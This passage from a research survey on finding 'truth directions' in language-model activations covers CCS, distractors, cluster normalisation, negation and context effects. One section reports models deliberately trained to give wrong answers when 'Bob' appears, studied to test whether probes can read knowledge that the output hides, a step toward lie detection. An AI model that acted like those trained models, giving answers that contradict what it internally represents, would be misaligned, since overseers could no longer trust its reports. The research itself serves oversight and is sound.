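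In the third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It contained three worked examples from DBpedia in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, which she refused to name because of her anti-capitalist views. Half of the test texts were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. The top principal component and k-means were mostly correct on both companies and other topics.

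This result is less robust than the other two. T5-FLAN-XXL answered accurately with and without Alice's bias. In T5-11B, the probes seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that the effect did not replicate in three other models, where CCS remained highly accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried to show that CCS could find the beliefs of political groups, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. In a post about the paper, they list several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and the hypothesis being false. Most of them still thought it was 90–95% likely to be correct.

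### Prompts without an added distractor

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A second version began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and a third described these as instructions given to a "Professor Smith". In Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods were more accurate with the longer prompts, especially the top principal component and k-means. The differences were less systematic in T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy in T5-11B was mostly at chance.

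Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. The instructions may instead have changed what the model computed. If the model worked out whether the answer was literally true only when instructed to, no method could have read this from its activations under the default prompt. Either way, a researcher without labels would not know which prompt to trust.

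The researchers also measured how often CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate, for example, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. The actual agreement was higher than independence predicts in every case. Since the top principal component ignores logical consistency, the researchers take the high agreement as a sign that consistency contributes little to CCS. Some of the agreement could come from differences in difficulty between questions, because two methods that both track truth tend to fail on the same hard ones.

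### Why a shared word doesn't cancel

The results with "Banana" and "Shed" are puzzling at first because both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so its contribution should cancel in the difference. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also have a high consistency loss, 1 for every pair, because it would output 1 for both texts in half of the pairs and 0 for both in the other half.

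The word can survive only if its effect on the activation depends on the label. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first is 3 for "positive" and −3 for "negative", and the second is 2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed". The third is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

| Random word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" | Difference | Centred difference |
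|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | (3, 2, 1) | (−3, 2, −1) | (6, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Shed | (3, −2, −1) | (−3, −2, 1) | (6, 0, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |

Mean subtraction removes the first number, and the second cancels in the difference, as expected. The third number remains, and its sign shows which word the texts contain. A probe that reads the third number satisfies both CCS losses, because the two texts in each pair have opposite values.

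If true texts also had 0.5 in a fourth position and false ones −0.5, the centred differences would be 1 or −1 along truth. Their variance would be 1 along truth and 4 along the combination, so the top principal component would correspond to the random word.

The third number is an exclusive-or (XOR) feature. It is −1 when either the label is "positive" or the random word is "Banana", but not both. No linear probe could compute this from the first two numbers, because they place the four texts at the corners of a rectangle, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The XOR therefore needs its own direction.

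Another way to read the table is that the label has a slightly different effect next to each word. "Positive" adds (3, 0, 1) when the word is "Banana" and (3, 0, −1) when it is "Shed". The same problem arises when "Yes" adds different amounts in two prompt templates.

Truth is also a combination of this kind, because "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true only if the label "Yes" matches the correct answer. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them points out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more normalisation. A method that removed every combination involving the label would also remove truth.

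### Do models really represent such combinations?

Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted this explanation. In the discussion, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper under discussion, suggested that when a model represents two features linearly, it will often represent their XOR linearly too. Marks found this implausible, tested it, and reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

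Marks used statements about the locations of cities, with and without "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on the activation of the final full stop at layer 14 of Llama 2 13B, including one to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. This combination has no obvious use, but the probe was almost perfectly accurate on new statements. When Marks subtracted the average activation of the statements with "not" from that group, and did the same for the statements without it, probes could no longer detect "not" itself but could still detect the combination.

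To check whether any large network would give this result, he shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but on the XOR of the two they did no better than the 75% that a linear probe can reach without a separate XOR direction. So something the model learns in training seems to make the XOR readable by a probe.

Participants in the discussion suggested that parts of the network that process one feature may also process the other, so that each feature's representation changes slightly when the other is present. This would produce the pattern in the table even if the XOR were only a side effect. They also suggested that early layers may compute many combinations of features before the model has determined which ones later layers will need. Shah expected both useful and accidental combinations to exist.

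The explanation matters because there are so many possible distractors. Ten features form 1,013 combinations of two or more, 45 of which are pairs. If all of these were as prominent as the original features, a probe trained on one kind of text should regularly fail on another, but many probes carry over reasonably well. Shah therefore expected combinations to be less prominent than basic features, and Marks's results support this. In his data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their combination appeared only from the sixth onwards.

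Mean subtraction changes this order for contrast pairs because it removes the label but not its combinations with other features. The authors suspect that without this step, CCS would have found the label itself rather than its combination with the distractor in nearly all their experiments. In the example, the label contributes 6 to every difference before mean subtraction and nothing afterwards, which leaves the combination as the largest feature.

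### Subtracting averages within clusters

If a researcher knew that half the texts contained "Banana", the remedy would be to compute separate averages for each word. In the example, this would remove (6, 0, 2) from the differences for "Banana" and (6, 0, −2) from those for "Shed", leaving only truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, extends this idea to distractors that nobody has noticed. The method has four steps:

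1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each of them and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train CCS or compute the top principal component from the results.

The first step prevents the clustering from removing truth, because the label and truth have opposite values in the two texts and cancel in the average. In the example, the averages are (0, 2, 0) for "Banana" and (0, −2, 0) for "Shed", so the clustering sorts the pairs by the word alone. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, doesn't require the number of clusters in advance.

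Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with random words on IMDB reviews, using Mistral 7B and several other models. For Mistral 7B, the average accuracy on sentiment was:

| Method | Ordinary mean subtraction | Subtraction within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. The researchers used clusters only for training and subtracted ordinary averages from the test data, because they wanted directions that also work on texts unlike those in any training cluster. The gain therefore comes from a better direction, not easier test data.

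These results support the explanation based on combinations, since the method works by removing them. But clustering can fail when the distractor doesn't form clear groups, and the two answers now also have to be balanced within every cluster. Clusters could be as small as five pairs, and at that size chance alone typically puts t̄ about 0.45 away from zero.

Directions that combine truth with the distractor also remain. The differences along such a direction could point towards truth in the texts with "Banana" and towards falsehood in those with "Shed".

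The paper acknowledges that the method also doesn't address whether a direction reflects the model's knowledge or the beliefs of someone the model is simulating. In the example of Alice, her answer is always the opposite of the correct one within a cluster of texts about companies. Both her answer and the truth differ between the two texts in a pair, so averaging within the cluster can't remove one and keep the other.

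### Are there only a few truth-like features?

In response to this problem, Burns hypothesised that a model would represent only a few features that behave like truth, and that one of them would be whether a text is actually true. A search could then return all the candidates, and a little more information would identify the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues expect many more candidates. A model trained on internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and its activations have room for a very large number of features. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. More consistency requirements might rule out the "Banana" feature but not the beliefs of a well-simulated person. Even a few candidates might be hard to choose between if they all agreed with the available labels.

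This argument is mostly conceptual. The experiment with political beliefs was meant to support it but failed, and the one with Alice's implied opinion has not held up well in other models. In their post, the researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help implement a strategy for aligning AI systems, but only 70% confident that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. They said they would be more optimistic if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether a search had recovered the model's own knowledge.

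One commenter objected that a model like Chinchilla, which has only learned to predict human text, has no knowledge apart from its simulations of people. If so, the search could at best find something like an average of what people believe. This is partly a dispute about words, because what people believe about Paris, for example, is mostly true. The distinction matters more for questions that people usually get wrong.

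### Twenty probes, or one feature?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger tried to count truth-like features more directly. He trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

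Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. The drop was especially small in UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that at least 20 perpendicular directions are candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing between them would take a lot of extra information. Combinations of these directions often work too, and including or leaving out each of the 20 already gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

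A reply under the post, apparently by Burns, argues that perpendicular directions need not be different features. Suppose all true texts have the activation (1, 1, 1) and all false ones (−1, −1, −1). The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but each classifies every text correctly. When two groups are far apart in a large space, many planes can separate them. The relevant test is whether the probes give different answers to new questions, which Roger did not measure.

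Roger also deleted the difference of means between true and false texts from the activations. Afterwards, both CCS and probes trained with labels did no better than chance. This result can't show how many truth-like features there are, although the reply presents it as a sign that there is only one. Deleting the difference of means gives the two groups the same average, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, linear classifiers should fail even if the difference came from several features, such as truth and what most people believe.

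He also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset, so CCS does find something the datasets share. Random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when the better of the two signs was chosen. CCS was accurate on new questions, but its loss on them was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4, so the low loss on the training questions was partly due to overfitting. Probes with such high loss often classified both answers to a question as true, or both as false, though the difference between the two outputs could still identify the right answer.

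In GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer lowered the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, but not the accuracy of logistic regression. The drop was smaller when CCS used activations from eight layers earlier. Roger suggests that the last layer mainly holds information about the next token, so the direction CCS finds there may reflect how the text will continue more than what the model knows.

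### Models trained to give wrong answers

In most of these tests, truth and the model's output usually agree, so a probe that tracks the output looks as if it tracks knowledge. Mallen and Belrose separated the two by training models to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" does. In addition problems, for example, the models are trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if it equals the true result with its first digit increased by one. The researchers trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96 models.

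The activations still contained the right answers when the models gave wrong ones. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for a similar probe on Alice's prompts. A real application would have no correct labels for such cases, so the main test used probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

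They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts set the ceiling, with an average AUC of 0.87. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor, with an average AUC of 0.53, also measured against the correct answers. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

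| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS | 54% |
| Top principal component | 54% |
| Top principal component, trained on all questions | 36% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

*Averages across models and datasets. Unless noted, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easy questions.*

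The best method recovered 89% when the test questions were not limited to harder ones. These results are good evidence that a direction can track what is true even when the model's output does not. In later layers, however, probes trained with labels sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the truth. Mallen and Belrose therefore used the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on the kind of questions it was trained on.

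The last two rows count against unsupervised searches. The main advantage of CCS is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, including Bob's hard ones, but training on all the questions made it much worse. However, CCS and the top principal component rarely switched from tracking truth to tracking Bob's answers, so their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and Belrose suggest looking for a method that keeps this property but uses labels.

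In Mistral 7B, using a random mixture of prompt templates instead of a single template also lowered the share recovered by CCS from 67% to −1%, and the share recovered by the top principal component from 59% to 6%. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised these shares to 52% and 64%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs changed little, recovering 87% with one template and 83% with the mixture.

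The setup favours probes in one respect, because these models learned Bob's errors in a short final round of training while still having to answer correctly for Alice. A natural way to do both is to keep the correct answer in the activations and change only the output. If training never required a model to compute the correct answer in the same context, its activations might contain nothing for a probe to find.

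### Distractors in more realistic data

A later test of an unsupervised method supports the same conclusion as the experiments with Alice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for consistent labels, and tests it on a task designed to be impossible. In each pair of generated poems, only one mentioned the word "sun", and that poem was always labeled "correct". The prompt asked only which poem was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method did no better than random guessing. It can find a concept that is already prominent in the model, but not one that exists only in the researchers' labels.

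Canavan and colleagues used distractors that could plausibly occur in real data. They added sycophantic phrasing, unusual punctuation or changes of tense to solutions of school maths problems, regardless of whether the solutions were correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most prominent of these features made the methods less accurate.

They also used datasets that can be classified in two ways. Statements in the LIAR dataset, for example, can be sorted by truth or by political leaning. The prompt specified which classification the researchers wanted, but most methods found the more prominent one regardless. This was political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments, a set of online comments. Prompting methods had similar problems, so using the model's output instead of its activations doesn't avoid them.

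Another test, on the 70-billion-parameter version, mixed the maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. An ideal method would have given the opinions intermediate scores, but some unsupervised methods learned to separate maths from politics. One prompting method, which repeatedly used the model's own predictions as examples, ended up rating all the politically liberal answers as correct.

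Combining several principal components kept the search from finding political leaning on LIAR, but it did not keep it from finding toxicity on Civil Comments. The researchers could see this difference because they had labels for both classifications. Canavan and colleagues note that someone using these methods without labels would get no warning that the search had found the wrong feature.

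## How far a truth direction carries over

A direction that perfectly separates true from false statements in one dataset may track something that correlates with truth only in that dataset. One check is to apply it to other topics and kinds of sentences. Each new set of texts on which it still works rules out some of the other properties it might be tracking.

### Simple statements for a strict test

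Marks and Tegmark wrote datasets for this check using only simple, uncontroversial statements that the models almost certainly understood, so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. Some statements place a city in a country ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), some translate Spanish words, and some compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They made other datasets by inserting "not", replacing "larger" with "smaller", or joining two statements about cities with "and" or "or".

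A statement's wording does little to predict whether it is true. Each country appears about as often in false city statements as in true ones, so a probe can't learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. In the statements with "and", each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so the whole statement is true with probability 1/2.

The researchers first looked for the activations that affect the model's answer, using prompts that ended with a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the words "This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. In Llama 2 13B, the answer changed when they replaced activations at the city's name or at the end of the prompt, as expected. It also changed when they replaced those at the end of the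 statement, including its full stop, which suggests that the model stores a judgement about the whole statement there. The 70B model showed the same pattern for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so the full stop isn't always the right place to look, even within one family of models.

The agreement between directions from different datasets depended on the size of the model. In the 7B model, activations for number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction for "larger" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller". In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both kinds of comparison.

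Probes also carried over better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whichever training method the researchers used. The number comparisons and the translations share very little vocabulary, so wording is unlikely to explain the result.

### Truth or mere probability

True sentences also tend to be more probable text, and language models learn to predict text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigned to it was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. Negation reverses this relationship, with correlations of −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France"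 makes the statement false.

Marks and Tegmark also created 10,000 texts that make no particular factual claim. Each ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. Probes trained to distinguish these endings were accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where true statements were less probable. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore fail on some datasets where the truth probes succeeded.

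Marks and Tegmark point out that because their statements are uncontroversial, they can't use them to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also limit "truth" to factual statements, so their definition doesn't cover correct answers to questions or insincere compliments.

### Making false statements look true

To test whether models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third to judge. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe.

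Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements, the effect of the edit is:

effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the edit raises it to 0.42 for false ones, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the edit left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it raised D for false statements to the value for true ones. The formula for true statements works the same way in reverse.

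| Texts used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

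*Effects on Spanish translations of directions computed as differences of means.*

None of these directions came from Spanish translations, so the large effects are good evidence that something the datasets share influences the models' answers. However, the direction for probable text also had a considerable effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. The same experiment on negated translations, where the correlation is strongly negative, would better separate truth from probability.

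Adding "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on the translations but reduced the direction's effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. In the steering experiments described earlier, more accurate detection also failed to improve control over the model.

### Why "not" reverses a probe

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations for true and false affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the classifier failed on the same statements with "not" inserted. They concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

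Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The other, t_P, depends on polarity. It points towards the true statements if they are affirmative, but towards the false ones if they contain a negation. They approximate the activation of a statement as:

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P

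Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), and leave out μ. An affirmative true statement has the activation (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), and a negated true one has (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2). For affirmative statements alone, the difference of means is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

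| Statement | True? | Activation | Dot product with (2, 4) | Dot product with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain. | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction from affirmative statements misclassifies both negated statements, while the direction from all four statements makes no errors. The second number in each activation is positive whenever the sentence mentions France, with or without "not". This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that a probe trained on affirmative statements may detect close associations, such as the one between Paris and France.

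A probe trained on affirmative statements doesn't always swap true and false on negated ones. The dot product of its direction with a negated true statement is 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), where the vertical bars stand for length. This is negative if t_P is longer than t_G, zero if they are equally long, and positive if t_G is longer. The change in sign could explain what Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13B model. The directions that separated true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, later perpendicular, and eventually aligned. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on affirmative statements swapped true and false on negated ones only in early layers.

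Adding a few negated statements to the training data may not be enough. If a share q of the statements is affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference of means is:

δ = 2t_G + 2(2q − 1)t_P

In the example, this direction classifies negated statements correctly only if q is below 62.5%. The problem has the same form as the imbalance between "Yes" and "No" answers, with polarity in place of the ending.

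### How well two directions fit real models

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by minimising the squared error of their formula. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, animals and inventors, and tested the vectors on topics left out of the calculation. In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false well for both kinds of statement. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

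Vicidomini found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A truth direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, that similarity implies t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G in that model.

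However, the role of the training data is less clear than these results suggest. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated statements even when the training data included some. But adding negated statements largely solved the problem in the experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues. Differences between the datasets may partly explain the conflicting results, since Marks and Tegmark describe the statements in the earlier studies as confusing.

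Bürger and colleagues also tested whether two directions are enough. For each dataset, they averaged the activations of the true and the false statements separately and subtracted the dataset's overall average. With affirmative statements alone, the top principal component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages. With negated statements included, the top two explained a little more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements with "and" or "or" and statements in German produced no third prominent component. However, averaging makes truth look more dominant than it is. The two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the original activations.

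Some information about truth also remained after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions. A new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so the activations must contain features that correlate with truth only within a topic. When the training data also included statements with "and", probes again worked on statements of this kind about other topics. The researchers therefore claim only that truth occupies at least two dimensions.

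*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reports three directions for city statements in Llama 2 7B, which separate statements by truth, by whether the country is correct, and by whether the statement contains "not". The first two correspond to t_G and t_P. The third doesn't appear in the count by Bürger and colleagues because all statements in each of their datasets have the same polarity, so subtracting the dataset's average removes it. The two results therefore agree. Bürger and colleagues' classifier also uses a direction for "not", because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cutoffs.

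### Negation in harmful statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applies a similar idea to CCS in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The texts are pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so a CCS probe produces four outputs per pair. The paper's Contradiction Index measures whether the probe accepts or rejects both statements at once:

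CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

If the outputs for "Yes" are 0.92 and 0.14 and those for "No" are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If all four outputs are 0.5, it is 0.5. A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares outputs that should be equal, such as agreement with the safe statement and disagreement with the harmful one. It is zero for a perfectly consistent probe, but also for one that always outputs 0.5, so it isn't informative without the other measures.

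In some pairs, only the word "not" distinguishes the safe statement from the harmful one. A probe could separate these by detecting the extra word, regardless of its meaning. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated the original pairs consistently, which suggests that their probes depended on the meaning of "not". Larger models had higher accuracy, and models trained to follow instructions were more consistent.

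These results concern harm, not factual truth. A probe could separate the pairs by social approval without representing whether a statement is true. The results therefore match those of Bürger and colleagues only in showing that probes need to be tested on opposites.

### What comes before the sentence

Most of these experiments test a statement by itself. Schouten and colleagues put a premise in front of it, such as "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet". They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models, using picture descriptions and school science questions. A relevant premise should change how likely the statement seems, while an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should not.

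| Science questions, Llama 2 7B | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average output without a premise | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After premises that support the statement | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| After premises that contradict it | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Effect of random characters, relative to real premises | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Effect of unrelated premises, relative to real premises | 0.79 | 0.61 |

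*Results for the difference of means at the layer with the highest accuracy.*

Relevant premises moved the output in the right direction, even for a probe trained without premises. But for many of the other probes trained without them, random characters or unrelated sentences changed the output about as much as the relevant premise did. The ratio of the irrelevant text's effect to the premise's effect can be high simply because the premise had little effect on some statements, although Schouten and colleagues left out extreme values when averaging. Training with premises reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 13B Llama 2 model did not consistently make fewer such errors than the 7B model, whereas Marks and Tegmark saw improvement with size on isolated statements.

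The prompts also labelled some premises "incorrect". A model could accept this label or rely on its own judgement of the premise. In the later layers, the label had a stronger effect on the OLMo model trained to follow instructions than on the version without this training. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to treat what the text asserts as true, even if this conflicts with its own judgement. If so, a truth direction might measure whether a sentence is consistent with the preceding text rather than whether it is true.

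To test whether the direction takes part in this process, the researchers shifted the premises' activations along it in layers 8 to 14 of the 13B model. Making a premise look less true lowered the probe's output by up to about ten percentage points for statements that follow from it, and raised the output for statements that contradict it. The effect is modest, but it shows that the position of one sentence along the direction influences the position of the next.

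Accuracy alone would not have shown some of these differences. On the picture descriptions, one variant of CCS reached 63% accuracy although its output barely depended on the premises. People wrote the statements in that dataset, and their wording often gives away the answer, so a probe can do better than chance without using the picture's description.

These were short contexts. In the long conversations mentioned earlier, context could even reverse the reading of a CCS probe.

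### When "valid" looks like "true"

A truth direction may also respond to an argument's conclusion when the question is whether the argument is logically valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found the similar validity and plausibility directions described earlier, also measured how much plausibility influences the models' judgements of validity. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, with plausible and implausible conclusions for each type.

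Their measure, the content effect, averages two gaps in accuracy. For valid arguments, it takes the accuracy with plausible conclusions minus the accuracy with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it does the reverse. For Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, the content effect is:

½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

An effect of 0 would mean that plausibility made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that it determined every answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096 in this model and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B.

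Adding or subtracting the validity or plausibility direction in late layers reversed almost all of the model's judgements about that property, but the same edits in early layers had almost no effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues also report that each direction changed judgements about the other property. Across their ten models, the content effect was stronger where the two directions were more similar. They then built steering vectors that separated the two concepts, which reduced the content effect and improved accuracy.

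The steering results are better evidence than the cosine similarities because they show that one direction affects both kinds of judgement. But the edits worked only in late layers, close to the output, and "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so the shared part may reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than how it represents the argument. The directions remained similar in Qwen3-14B even when step-by-step reasoning had nearly removed the content effect, so similar directions don't make errors inevitable.

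### Facts the model does and does not know

A model can't represent a statement as true if it has no information about the fact. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by choosing easy statements. Vicidomini studied it in 14 small models by measuring how often each could complete a factual sentence correctly. The facts came from the CounterFact dataset, which includes obscure ones such as the native languages of minor historical figures. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 64 of 200 sentences correctly. It may have information about more of the facts than that, because a model can have the information and still continue the sentence in another way.

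Vicidomini then compared a single direction, the main direction of the differences between true and false statements, with a probe that could use the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were:

| Statements | Pairs | AUC of the single direction | AUC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model can complete | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
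| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The single direction did better than chance on all three datasets. For each one, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs 200 times and chose the best layer again each time. None of these runs matched the actual AUC.

Both methods did worse on CounterFact than on common facts, as expected if the model knows fewer of the answers, but the gap between the methods hardly changed. It became large only when Vicidomini mixed two datasets, which suggests that the best direction depends on the type of fact and that a single direction is a compromise. Separate directions for different categories of facts also differed from one another, which supports this. The pattern of similarities between these directions was alike in the 14 models, with positive agreement in all 91 pairs of models.

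According to Vicidomini, the gap also narrows within each family of models as they know more facts. The paper's own numbers support this only in part:

| Model | Facts completed | AUC of the single direction | Gap to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.051 |
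| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 0.844 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.098 |

*Families with more than one model, all tested on CounterFact.*

The gap narrows in the Llama models and most of the Qwen models, but widens slightly in the Granite models and a lot in the Gemma models. A more consistent pattern is that, within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, the single direction separates true from false more accurately in models that know more. This is still weak evidence about knowledge, since these models also differ in size or training. A more direct test would be to split CounterFact into facts that a model can and can't complete, and compare the two groups within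 that model.

If separation depends on knowledge, a low AUC may mean that the direction is wrong or that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Vicidomini recommends checking what a model can do before studying its activations. In an informal test, Qwen2.5-1.5B could not complete simple chains of comparison with invented words, so searching for a truth direction on such problems would have been pointless.

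### True sentences and honest speakers

Lying is different from saying something false, which matters because many researchers hope to use truth directions to detect lies. A speaker may say something false by mistake, or mislead people using only true sentences. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that is told to answer incorrectly and replies that Paris is in Egypt. The sentence is false, but the model is only following instructions.

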